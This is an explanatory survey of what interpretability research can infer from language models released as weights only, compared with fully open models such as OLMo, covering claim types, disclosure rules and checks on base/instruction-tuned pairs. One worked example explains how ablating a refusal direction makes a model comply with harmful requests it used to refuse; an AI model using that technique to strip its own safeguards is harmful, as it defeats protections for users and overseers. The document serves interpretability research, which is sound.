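# What interpretability research can and cannot learn from models released as weights only

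## What a weight-only release contains and what it withholds

A weight-only model is a language model whose developer publishes the final weights, the tokenizer and the architecture but withholds the training data, the full training recipe and the intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Examples include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, Google's Gemma and the smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. Most interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a neural network and how they produce its behaviour, uses such models. Fully open models, such as the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, also come with their training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints.

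With the finished weights, a researcher can observe and alter everything the model computes. But many of the conclusions people want to draw are about how the model was trained, such as whether a behaviour came from instruction training or from a particular body of text. How far researchers can draw such conclusions from the weights depends on what the developer did before the release.

### How developers make a language model

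A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or piece of a word, given the tokens before it. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) divides such a model into two main components. The first is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and the embeddings, which turn each token into numbers. The second is the weights, which are arranged in a stack of blocks. The architecture determines how numbers pass from block to block, and training sets the weights.

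*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of training for a fully open family of models. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as crawled web text and scientific papers. Mid-training continues on 100 billion tokens that the developers selected to improve mathematics, code and question answering. Training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens, depending on the model's size, then prepares the model for long documents and produces the base model.

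Post-training turns the base model into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and answers in a chat format. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains the model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own outputs and receives rewards for them, often based on whether a mathematical answer is right or a program runs. These stages use far less data than pretraining. For OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports 22.4 terabytes of text for pretraining and 5.14 terabytes for mid-training, compared with 939,000 samples for SFT, 378,000 for DPO and 29,900 for RL.

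| Stage | Training material | What a weight-only release includes | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Trillions of tokens of general text and code | Nothing from this stage alone | The text, its order, all checkpoints |
| Mid-training | A smaller, selected mix | Often the resulting base model | The mix, the checkpoints before and during the stage |
| SFT | Example responses | Usually nothing | The examples, the SFT checkpoint |
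| DPO | Pairs of responses | Usually nothing | The pairs, the DPO checkpoint |
| RL | The model's own outputs, with scores | The final instruction-tuned model | The prompts, the reward, the checkpoints during the stage |

Some developers publish less than this. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, has no public base model. The last column is empty for Olmo 3 because its developers released the exact data mixes, the larger pools they drew them from, the code and the intermediate checkpoints.

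In the open pipelines, the line between base and instruction-tuned models is less clear than the names suggest. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data and written-out reasoning into mid-training to prepare the model for later training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) did much the same in *Instella*, a fully open model from the chipmaker AMD with three billion parameters. Their second pretraining stage, of 58 billion tokens, includes several collections of chat conversations, one of which, Tülu 3, they also used in SFT. The same pretraining stage includes 28.5 million tokens of mathematics problems that they made with the help of an instruction-tuned Qwen model. A base model may therefore already have been trained on a good deal of assistant-style text, some of it generated by another model, and nobody outside the company can check how much if only the weights are released.

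Published weights may also be a merge of several training runs. Liu and colleagues ran Instella's second stage three times with different random seeds and combined the three sets of weights into one. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 likewise merges two parallel mid-training runs. No single training run leads to a merged file, and nothing in the file indicates the merge.

### Activations, directions and interventions

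As a model processes text, each block produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Instella has 36 blocks, and each list contains 2,560 numbers. A researcher can treat each list as a vector in a 2,560-dimensional space and look for a direction that represents a concept or behaviour.

Suppose a researcher runs a model on a few hundred French sentences and their English translations and records the activations h at one block. Subtracting the English average from the French average gives a candidate direction for "French":

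d = mean(h, French) − mean(h, English)

If new French and English sentences separate cleanly along d, the activations carry information about the language of the text, but the model might not use it. To test whether it does, the researcher replaces h with h + αd as the model processes an English prompt, where α sets the strength of the change. If the model then continues in French, and adding a random vector of the same length has no such effect, the activations along d influence the language of the output.

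The intervention requires only the weights and the code to run them. It supports a causal claim about this model, at this block, on prompts like these. The model may also produce the same behaviour in other ways, and the experiment doesn't show when the direction arose or which text produced it.

### Four kinds of claim

The phrase "the French direction" can stand for four different claims, and much of the trouble with weight-only models arises when researchers gather evidence for one claim and then assert another.

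A *mechanism claim* describes how the finished model works, such as the claim that it selects its output language partly through the direction d. Researchers can test this with open weights alone by intervening on d, with controls, and repeating the intervention on prompts that were not used to find d. The claim does not automatically extend to other models, or even to a second training run of the same recipe, because a release normally contains the result of only one run.

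A *difference claim* compares two released models, stating that the instruction-tuned model relies on d and its base model relies on it less or not at all. To test this, a researcher needs both sets of weights and one test that treats the two models fairly, which is possible with a weight-only pair. The comparison establishes that something between the two releases changed the mechanism.

A *stage claim* attributes a change in a model to a particular training stage, for example "DPO made the model rely on d". To test one, a researcher needs a checkpoint from just before the stage and another from just after it. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how post-training changes models' use of their internal representations, compares two checkpoints for Gemma 3 4B (base and instruction-tuned) and four for OLMo 2 7B (base, SFT, DPO and final RL). Apertus 1.5 8B, a fully open Swiss model,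 went through SFT, then RL, then DPO and then a last alignment stage, so a researcher who assumes the textbook order for an undocumented model may be wrong. The study also includes a version of OLMo 3 7B that its developers trained with RL directly on the base model. This version shows what RL does without prior SFT, which a single chain of checkpoints cannot show.

A *data claim* traces a mechanism back to particular training examples, as in "the translation exercises in the SFT set produced d". Supporting it requires the training examples and some way to connect them to the mechanism. Researchers can search the data for candidates and rank them using gradients, which measure how an example would push the weights. The most direct test is to retrain without the suspected examples and see whether the direction still forms, which requires the data, the recipe and a starting checkpoint.

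### When open weights are enough

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) ask, for each research goal, whether a closed model such as ChatGPT suffices and whether an open-weight model does. They call a model "open-weight" if its complete weights, its tokenizer, its architecture and working code are available, a definition that both weight-only and fully open models meet.

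Both closed and open-weight models can provide an existence proof, which shows that some system can do a thing at least once. Both can also produce solutions that someone can verify, such as a mathematical proof. Open weights are sufficient for evaluating a model, comparing models and interpreting them from behaviour, while closed models allow these "only in principle". Mechanistic interpretability, which looks at internal states, is impossible with closed models and "sometimes" possible with open weights.

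Michaelov and colleagues trace these verdicts to three problems. The first is versioning, because a company can change a hosted product without notice. They cite a test of recognizing prime numbers on which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by up to 60% between March and June 2023. A downloaded file stays fixed, though they still advise recording the date and source of the download and keeping a copy. The second is credit assignment, the difficulty of telling the language model apart from the hidden prompts, filters and tools around it. This problem disappears when researchers run the weights themselves. The third is restricted information, most of which open weights remove by giving researchers the full output probabilities and all internal states.

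The answer is "sometimes" because weight-only releases leave out material that some research needs. Questions about the role of training data often require some combination of the data, checkpoints and gradients, and several runs with different seeds allow stronger inferences. Michaelov and colleagues define interpretability broadly, to include both the search for circuits inside a model and the attribution of behaviour to training data. Of the four kinds of claim above, mechanism and difference claims can mostly be tested with open weights, while stage and data claims mostly require more than the weights.

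Their plain "yes" for evaluation deserves more caution than the word suggests, because they later warn that an unknown overlap between training and test data can be a substantial confound. Open weights establish what a model outputs on a test, but they alone don't establish whether a high score reflects ability or memory. The same doubt applies to a circuit found on those test items. The framework is also an argument from what each level of access makes observable, and it does not measure how often published studies overreach.

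### What developers disclose in words

Developers describe some of what they do not release. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists the number of chips Google used for each model but describes the make-up of the pretraining data in one sentence, as a large and diverse collection of web documents, code, images and, for some sizes, audio, up to January 2025. That sentence does not give a token total, proportions or dataset names. For post-training, the report refers to the Gemma 3 approach, adds that the model now has a thinking mode, and lists the kinds of examples Google filtered out. Other developers have given rough quantities. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) collects several: 18 trillion tokens for Qwen2.5, and 15.6 trillion for Llama 3, of which about half was general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual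 text.

Such statements are useful but can leave important questions open. A cutoff of January 2025 is a reason to think that a test from 2026 was not in Gemma 4's pretraining data, although post-training data may be newer. DeepSeek wrote that it used only "plain web pages and e-books", with no synthetic data, for the base model of DeepSeek-V3. But web pages can contain text from chatbots, so the model may still have been trained on some. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, which quotes the passage, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that developers' average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, with training data among the most opaque subjects.

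The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, even for models released under open-source licences. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) applies this requirement to all stages of training, from pretraining to fine-tuning. Providers must list large public datasets and the most heavily crawled domains. They must also name the commercially available models whose outputs they trained on, which could help a researcher who suspects distillation. They need not reveal the exact mix of data or the individual works. They report the amount of text only as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion (a factor of ten thousand), or more than 10 trillion.

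Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Models that were on the market before August 2025, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, have until August 2027 to comply. California has required high-level summaries of training data since January 2026 (Sokhansanj, *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March, a court declined to suspend that law while xAI's lawsuit proceeds (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

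The number of published training-content summaries, which Europe requires for some models, has grown quickly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found five by 12 January 2026. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that grew out of their work, listed 80. The lab judges that 46 other models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, lack a required summary. Qwen, Llama and Kimi appear on none of its lists. For transparency, the lab gives the original Apertus an A, Gemma 4 a C+ and DeepSeek-V4 a D+.

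The grades reflect how well a summary serves people such as copyright holders, and a researcher would notice other gaps first. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that most providers named Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without stating which of its dated versions they had used, and that none had listed the websites they crawled. Google published one document for a whole family of models. Filling these gaps would reduce the guesswork but would not be enough to support a data claim. Researchers need the training text itself to search it for a test question, count how often a phrase occurs in it, compute a gradient from it, or retrain a model with one part of it removed.

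## Choosing between a widely used model and a fully open one

The choice of model limits the claims a study can support. Widely used models are mostly released as weights only, which largely rules out claims about training stages and training data. Fully open models such as OLMo 3 allow such claims, but far fewer people use them, and they are often smaller.

### What each family makes public

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by one of OLMo's developers, lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as models with open weights, and Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin as models that also come with training data and code. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between, because Nvidia releases much but not all of its data.

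The table sorts the releases into finer categories. A stage checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at the end of one post-training stage, such as SFT.

| Family | Base model | Post-training stage checkpoints | Pretraining checkpoints | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Qwen2.5, Qwen3 | Yes, except some Qwen3 sizes | No | No | No |
| Gemma 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
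| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | Yes | Only R1-Zero, a separate model trained with RL alone | No | No |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss | No | No | No | No |
| OLMo 3 | Yes | SFT, DPO and RL | Yes | Yes |
| SmolLM3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia | Yes | None (base models only) | Yes | Yes |
| Instella | Yes | SFT and DPO | One, from the end of the first stage | Yes |
| Apertus | Yes | Confirm for the version used | Yes | Yes, through scripts that rebuild it |
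| Olmicro | Yes | None (base models only) | 1,707 across five sizes | Yes |

The rows cover particular versions because developers do not release the same files with every version. Before planning a study on a 2026 release such as Qwen3.8, Gemma 4, DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, a researcher should check that the developer's page has every file the study needs for the exact model size.

The fully open releases also differ in what researchers can study with them. Pythia, a 2023 family from the research group EleutherAI, and Olmicro, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2026, can't be used to study post-training. Instella has separate SFT and DPO models, but its single earlier pretraining checkpoint can show only whether a mechanism existed by the end of the first stage.

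### The case for widely used models

The main reason to study a widely used model is that people depend on it. If Qwen has a flaw in how it handles medical questions, finding it matters more than finding the same flaw in a model that only researchers use. Michaelov and colleagues make a similar argument about closed products. They say that research on how AI affects people should generally examine the systems now in use, and that researchers should justify that choice explicitly.

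*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights. By March 2026, users had downloaded Qwen models 942 million times and Llama models 476 million times. Models from Ai2, which makes OLMo, had 14.8 million downloads in a count that began in August 2025. In February 2026, 69% of new fine-tuned and adapted models were built on Qwen, so what a researcher finds in a Qwen model may also be present in many models derived from it.

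Qwen's lead has since grown. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Fortune (2026) gave a total of 3 billion for six months, but CCPIT describes that figure as Qwen's cumulative total across all platforms.

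Download counts are only a rough guide to how much people rely on a model. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files, including those from automated software tests, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of customers may add only one download. Lambert and Brand note that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion, partly for this reason.

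Other measures give a different ranking. Lambert and Brand also counted how much text the ten most used open models processed each month on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to hosted models. Meta's share of that text fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Yet in May 2026 Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was the most downloaded model of its size, with 152 million downloads. OpenRouter is only one service, and many companies run Llama on their own machines. Still, a researcher who picks Llama because people depend on it should be able to say which people or products do.

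Researchers may also choose a weight-only model for its capability, since they can't study a behaviour in a model that doesn't have it. At 32 billion parameters, the gap is modest and depends on the task. In Ettinger and colleagues' tests, the fully open Olmo 3.1 Think 32B outscored the weight-only Qwen3 32B on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition (78.1 to 70.9) but trailed it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (57.5 to 67.3). Liu and colleagues describe a wider gap among small models before Instella, when fully open models with three billion parameters trailed weight-only ones considerably on tests of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge.

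The two groups differ more in size among their largest models. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, whereas the largest fully open models that Ettinger and colleagues tested have 70 billion. The largest weight-only models are also the closest outside researchers can get to the internals of a frontier system. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Hugging Face's autumn report put the lag at two to five months on some benchmarks, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026), a Chinese news article. According to the same article, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solve 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test.

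Those estimates may be too favourable. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Open models may have been trained on more of the public questions, or the private tests may measure different skills. Either way, a researcher who needs a particular ability should test the candidate models for it instead of relying on a general ranking.

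Widely used models also come with tools that would be expensive to rebuild. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope supplies trained sparse autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Gemma Scope 2 does the same for Gemma 3. Researchers without the hardware for a large model can use the US National Deep Inference Fabric. Michaelov and colleagues note that it gives free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

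There are also more weight-only models than fully open ones, which makes broad comparisons possible. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models 35,000 questions each about which of two objects was more similar to a third. They used the answers to map how each model arranges 128 concepts, such as "lion" and "banjo", and compared the maps with one drawn from human judgements. Instruction-tuned models matched the human map better than base models did.

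Researchers could not have assembled the study's 77 comparable models from fully open families. But the study's predictors were properties such as size, architecture and number of training tokens, not the content of the training text. Its results support the claim that instruction-tuned models tend to be more human-like in this respect, without showing which instruction data, if any, made them so.

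### The case for fully open models

With the training data and an early checkpoint, a researcher can test claims about the effects of a training stage or dataset by changing one part of the training and running it again. Most groups can't afford to rerun everything. Ettinger and colleagues needed about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips to produce Olmo 3 Think 32B, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Most experiments require much less computation, because a researcher can start from a late checkpoint and repeat only the stage of interest. Ettinger and colleagues also published smaller samples of their data, with 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for mid-training.

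Small model families further reduce the compute required. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, pretraining the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day on one machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The largest, with 2.7 billion, takes about a week on 16 such machines. Ai2 trained all five sizes with the same recipe, and a trend line through the scores of the smaller four predicted the average benchmark score of the largest to within 0.3 points. This result is encouraging for small experiments, but it doesn't guarantee that a mechanism will scale, because average scores can follow a smooth trend even when a particular circuit does not.

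When training data is public, researchers can also search it for test questions. Ettinger and colleagues consider it a problem that most RL experiments have started from models with undisclosed data. In some of those experiments, rewards unrelated to the right answer raised scores as much as correct rewards did. One suspected cause is that the models had already seen the test questions during mid-training. To rule this out in their own RL experiments, Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between the RL data and the earlier training text.

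Anyone can download the same Llama file and repeat a finding about the model's mechanisms, so repeatability is a weaker reason to choose a fully open model than it first appears. Full openness matters for findings about training, because others need the data and code to repeat them. Licences can also matter if a study produces modified weights. Lambert notes that Meta's Llama 4 licence requires "Llama" in the names of derived models and that the terms for Gemma 1 to 3 allow Google to restrict use remotely. Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 have the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

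A fully open model may not be typical of the ones people use. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and can read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Olmicro is newer but has an unusual design. Most language models use attention in every block, which lets each token draw directly on earlier ones. In Olmicro, 80% of the layers are instead recurrent, carrying information forward in a running summary. A circuit made of attention heads in Llama may therefore have no close counterpart in Olmicro.

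The choice between relevance and transparency depends largely on whether different model families learn the same mechanisms. If they do, a researcher loses little by studying OLMo and gains the training record. If they don't, even well-tested findings may not apply to the model the researcher wanted to understand. Researchers have to check this separately for each mechanism by repeating the finding in another family. Michaelov and colleagues recommend choosing models with complete information where possible, which is a sensible default for questions about how language models learn in general but a poor one for questions about a particular product.

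### Why social scientists are told to start small and open

Social scientists often use a language model as an instrument, for example to sort thousands of newspaper articles by topic. Stoltz and colleagues advise them to start with smaller, open models and then check the whole procedure against a test built for the task. Their main reason is that another team can replicate a finding only if it can reliably repeat the task, which is easier with a model that runs on ordinary hardware. Running the model locally also keeps research data off a company's servers, an advantage that weight-only models such as Gemma share.

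They also distrust benchmark scores as a reason to choose a bigger model, because developers can pick tests and competitors that make their model look good. One team re-examined seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that they had understated the models' performance before training with it, which made the reported gains unreliable. Even a fairly reported score on a general test may reveal little about how well a model sorts newspaper articles.

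The advice to "start small and open" applies only partly to interpretability. A sociologist can replace one text classifier with another if both agree with human coders, because the sociologist is studying the articles. An interpretability researcher is studying the model itself, so replacing it changes the research question. The advice still holds for developing a method, since mistakes take less time and compute to correct on a small model, and the training record can help explain a puzzling result.

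### Three questions and the models they call for

*How does a deployed model represent refusal?* Suppose a company runs Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a customer assistant. A researcher should study that model, since a result from OLMo would be a result about OLMo. The researcher finds a candidate refusal direction d in the same way as the French direction, using harmful requests and harmless ones with similar wording, and scales it to length 1. To test it, the researcher removes the part of each activation h that lies along d:

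h′ = h − (h · d)d

If removing d makes the model comply with new harmful requests that it used to refuse, and removing a random direction does not, the model relies on d to refuse. Adding d on harmless requests should make the model refuse them. The test must use the weights the company runs. If the company has fine-tuned the model, Meta's original file is a different model, and if a separate filter blocks some requests, the weights won't explain those refusals. If the assistant is a closed product such as ChatGPT, an open model can suggest why it refuses but can't confirm it.

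To learn when a circuit forms, a researcher needs a model family with many pretraining checkpoints, such as Pythia, OLMo 3 or Olmicro. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a computation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. The researcher finds the circuit in the finished model, tests for it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then tests every checkpoint in the interval where it appears. Ai2 saved most Olmicro checkpoints every 1,000 training steps, so the researcher can't date the circuit more precisely than that.

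The choice also depends on the circuit being studied. Pythia is adequate for a circuit that copies a name, and it has the ordinary attention design. Its developers also trained some sizes several times with different random seeds, so a researcher can check whether the time at which the circuit formed was an accident of one run. For a circuit that solves mathematics problems, Pythia is probably too weak, and OLMo 3 or Olmicro would be better.

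OLMo 3 and Instella are well suited to studying which training data caused a behaviour, because their data and the checkpoints from their training stages are public. Suppose an instruction-tuned model recommends seeing a doctor whenever someone mentions a symptom, however minor. A researcher who compares the checkpoints might find that the habit appears after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They can then search the SFT data for such replies, remove them and repeat SFT from the base model. A control run that removes the same number of random examples shows how much the habit varies for other reasons.

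With Instella, removing the replies and retraining means making three passes over up to 2.3 million examples, which takes far less compute than pretraining. If the retrained model still has the habit, the researcher also needs to search the chat conversations in Instella's second pretraining stage. With Llama, the researcher could fine-tune the base model on similar replies to show that such replies can produce the habit, but not that Meta's data did.

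## Checking that a base and instruction-tuned pair can be compared

Researchers often compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version to study the effects of post-training, since most weight-only releases include no checkpoints in between. If Llama 3.1 8B Instruct relies on a certain direction to refuse requests and the base model does not, post-training appears to have produced the difference.

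This reasoning works only if post-training started from the published base, the base had not already been trained on the kind of data that post-training uses, and the researcher tests both models under comparable conditions. Results can look clean even when one of these requirements is not met.

### Confirming that the base is the ancestor

The first place to look is the model card, the page that describes a released model. On Hugging Face, a fine-tuned model's card usually names its base. The two models' configuration files should also show the same number of layers and the same activation size, though their vocabulary sizes may differ because developers sometimes add tokens during post-training. Separately trained models can share an architecture, so a match shows only that one model could have been tuned from the other.

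The weights give stronger evidence. Fine-tuning usually changes them slightly, while separate pretraining runs start from different random values and end far apart. A researcher can treat each weight matrix as one long vector and compute the cosine similarity between the two models' versions of it:

cos(W₁, W₂) = (W₁ · W₂) / (‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖)

In the large matrices, values close to 1 suggest shared ancestry and values near 0 suggest independent training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns such a comparison into a statistical test whose null hypothesis is that the two models were trained independently. Under that hypothesis, training would have been just as likely to produce certain altered copies of a model, such as one with its hidden units reordered, as the original. The test compares the real pair's similarity with that of many altered pairs. If the real pair is more similar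 than every one of 99 altered pairs, the p-value is 1/100. The method confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. *Witness Overlap* (2026) addresses this with a third model from the same family. Suppose a base P has two fine-tuned descendants, A and B, and write a = A − P and b = B − P for the changes in their weights. Separate fine-tuning runs tend to move the weights in different directions, so in the simplest case a and b are perpendicular and equally long. Seen from P, the cosine between the paths to A and B is then 0. Seen from A, the path to P is −a and the path to B is b − a, which have a component in common:

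cos(−a, b − a) = ‖a‖² / (‖a‖ × √2 ‖a‖) ≈ 0.71

Of the three models, the parent is therefore the one from which the paths to the other two diverge most. To check an official pair, a researcher could use someone else's fine-tune of the base as the third model. Using a fine-tune of the instruction-tuned model instead would give a misleading result, because the same calculation would make the instruction-tuned model look like the parent.

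The method can also distinguish a model tuned from the released base from one that only shares an earlier checkpoint with it. A developer may start post-training from a checkpoint it never releases and finish training the published base separately. The two releases would be closely related, but the difference between them would include any training done only on the base.

Other methods look for less obvious signs of shared ancestry. *Who Built This Model?* (Chen, Shang and Liu, 2026) compared more than 110 pairs of open-weight models. It separated independently trained models by how strength was distributed within their weight matrices, and distinguished close relatives by how the matrices' main directions aligned. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) introduced a score that perfectly separated fine-tuned descendants from independent and distilled models in tests on GPT-2 and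 a small artificial network. A distilled model may behave like its teacher without having inherited any of its weights, which matters for the R1 distilled models.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) compares outputs instead of weights. It tests whether two models agree significantly more often than either would with unrelated models of the same kind. For a base and instruction-tuned pair, this check is weaker than comparing weights, because post-training is meant to change the outputs. There is little reason to rely on it when both sets of weights are available.

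### When no base model is public

Some instruction-tuned models have no published base model to compare them with. In *CONTRACTBENCH*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could use expiring links and security tokens correctly when calling online services. In the Qwen 3.5 family, they compared a base with its instruction-tuned version only at 9 billion parameters. They reported that the 27-billion and 397-billion versions had no public base, and that Gemma 4 had none either.

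A researcher should check such statements on the developer's own pages, because a developer may release a base later and published studies can be wrong about whether one is available. Wang and colleagues also report a score for a "Phi-4 14B Base". But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of what models know about real-world statistics, could not include Phi-4 in its comparison of base and instruction-tuned models because Microsoft had withheld the base over safety concerns. Wang and colleagues therefore probably scored the post-trained release.

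If the base model really is missing, the researcher can leave the pair out of the comparison or study a size that has both versions and limit the claim to that size. Wang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Qwen 3.5 models succeeded in 0% of attempts at 4 billion parameters, 56.6% at 9 billion and 70.7% at 397 billion, so a comparison at 9 billion is weak evidence about the largest model.

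A base model from an earlier generation is a poor substitute for the original base, because differences between the two models could also come from their separate pretraining runs. Fine-tuning the instruction-tuned model on ordinary web text may make it behave like a base model, but it does not restore the weights that post-training started from. Without the original base, a researcher can only make claims about the mechanisms in the instruction-tuned model.

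### When the base has already seen instructions

The developers of Olmo 3 and Instella disclose that they added instruction data late in pretraining. For a weight-only model, a researcher has to look for signs of this in the base model's behaviour. One sign is that the base model answers questions when nothing in the prompt tells it to. A model trained only to continue documents might respond to a question with more questions, as in an exam paper.

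Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response attempted an answer, regardless of quality. The Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base, which the paper calls "a nearly pure base model", did so least often. Llama 3.1 8B and the DeepSeek models attempted answers more often when the prompt presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

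They then tested two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics benchmarks with different prompt formats. The table shows the average scores.

| Prompt format | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen's chat format | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples, then the question | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| The conversation format used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 7.9 | 0.0 |

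The developers of Qwen2.5-Math used question-and-answer pairs from chat data during pretraining. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer, which would explain why the models do best when prompted with the question alone. Liu, Chen and colleagues also describe the base models as already resembling models that have had supervised fine-tuning. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on ten or so base models, likewise describes the Qwen2.5 base models as strong at following instructions.

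Another possible explanation for the 100% answering rate is that the models had already seen the questions followed by solutions, since all 500 came from the training set of MATH, a public benchmark. A better check would use newly written questions on several subjects and include an older base model for comparison.

Text from chatbots can also enter a base model through ordinary web pages. In an experiment on Gemma 2 2B, researchers gradually replaced the base model's layers with the corresponding ones from the instruction-tuned model. With half the layers replaced, the hybrid began to follow instructions but kept the base model's direct style. Early hybrids answered "Who trained you?" with "ChatGPT by OpenAI". The hybrid correctly named Gemma and Google only after the replacement had passed layers 20 to 25.

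The researchers propose that the instruction-tuned layers represented the speaker as a chatbot, and the remaining base layers supplied the most familiar chatbot from the pretraining data. This is plausible but untested, and it would only require the pretraining text to have discussed ChatGPT, not to have contained its outputs. A hybrid of two networks can also behave in ways that neither original does.

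Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) note in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* that nobody can rule out that newer base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs. They compare OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 to "pre-nuclear steel", made before atomic tests contaminated new steel with radioactive material. But davinci-002 is a hosted model with no public weights. For work on internals, Pythia is a closer equivalent, because its training text dates from 2020 or earlier.

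Instruction data in a base model's training set affects some conclusions more than others. A researcher who finds a mechanism in the base can still conclude that it existed before post-training, but not that it came from ordinary web text. If the mechanism is much stronger in the instruction-tuned model, the difference may understate the total effect of instruction data, since some of that effect may already be present in the base. Behavioural checks cannot prove that a base was trained without instruction data, because a model may have learned from such data without showing it on the questions the researcher chose.

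### When the two models need different prompts

Prompts for instruction-tuned models follow a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where the user's turn and the model's turn start. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when prompted in this format. The Qwen2.5-Math base models still worked in Qwen's chat format, though less well, so researchers have to test each base model separately.

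Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested whether post-training caused Qwen3-1.7B's tendency to bring up philosophy when asked open questions such as "what fascinates you?" They prompted the base model with plain text beginning "Answer the following question" and the instruction-tuned model in its chat format. The word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the instruction-tuned model's replies and in fewer than 9% of the base model's. For "experience", the figures were 35% and 15%.

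They consider this consistent with post-training having amplified an existing habit, but acknowledge that the comparison mixes the effect of post-training with that of the prompt format. A third test can separate the two. Let R be the measured result for a given model and format:

R(instruct, chat) − R(base, plain) = [R(instruct, plain) − R(base, plain)] + [R(instruct, chat) − R(instruct, plain)]

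The first bracket compares the two models in the same format, and the second measures the format's effect on the instruction-tuned model. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured only the two results on the left, so the instruction-tuned model's rate on plain prompts is missing. If "philosophy" still appeared in about 34% of those replies, the format would not explain the gap. If the rate dropped below 9%, the gap would depend on the chat format. Post-training could still be responsible, because it may have taught the model to use this vocabulary only in chats.

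*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) includes a partial version of this third test in its comparison of Llama 3.1 8B with its instruction-tuned version. The original prompts included "I believe the answer is", which assumes that "I" means the user. A base model has no stable convention for this, so the study tested the base model with wording that had no pronouns, then repeated the test on the instruction-tuned model with the same wording. The instruction-tuned model's prompts kept the chat template, so the layout still differed. Even so, the attention heads in the later layers had nearly identical effects in the two models, averaging 0.118 and 0.117 for the ten strongest.

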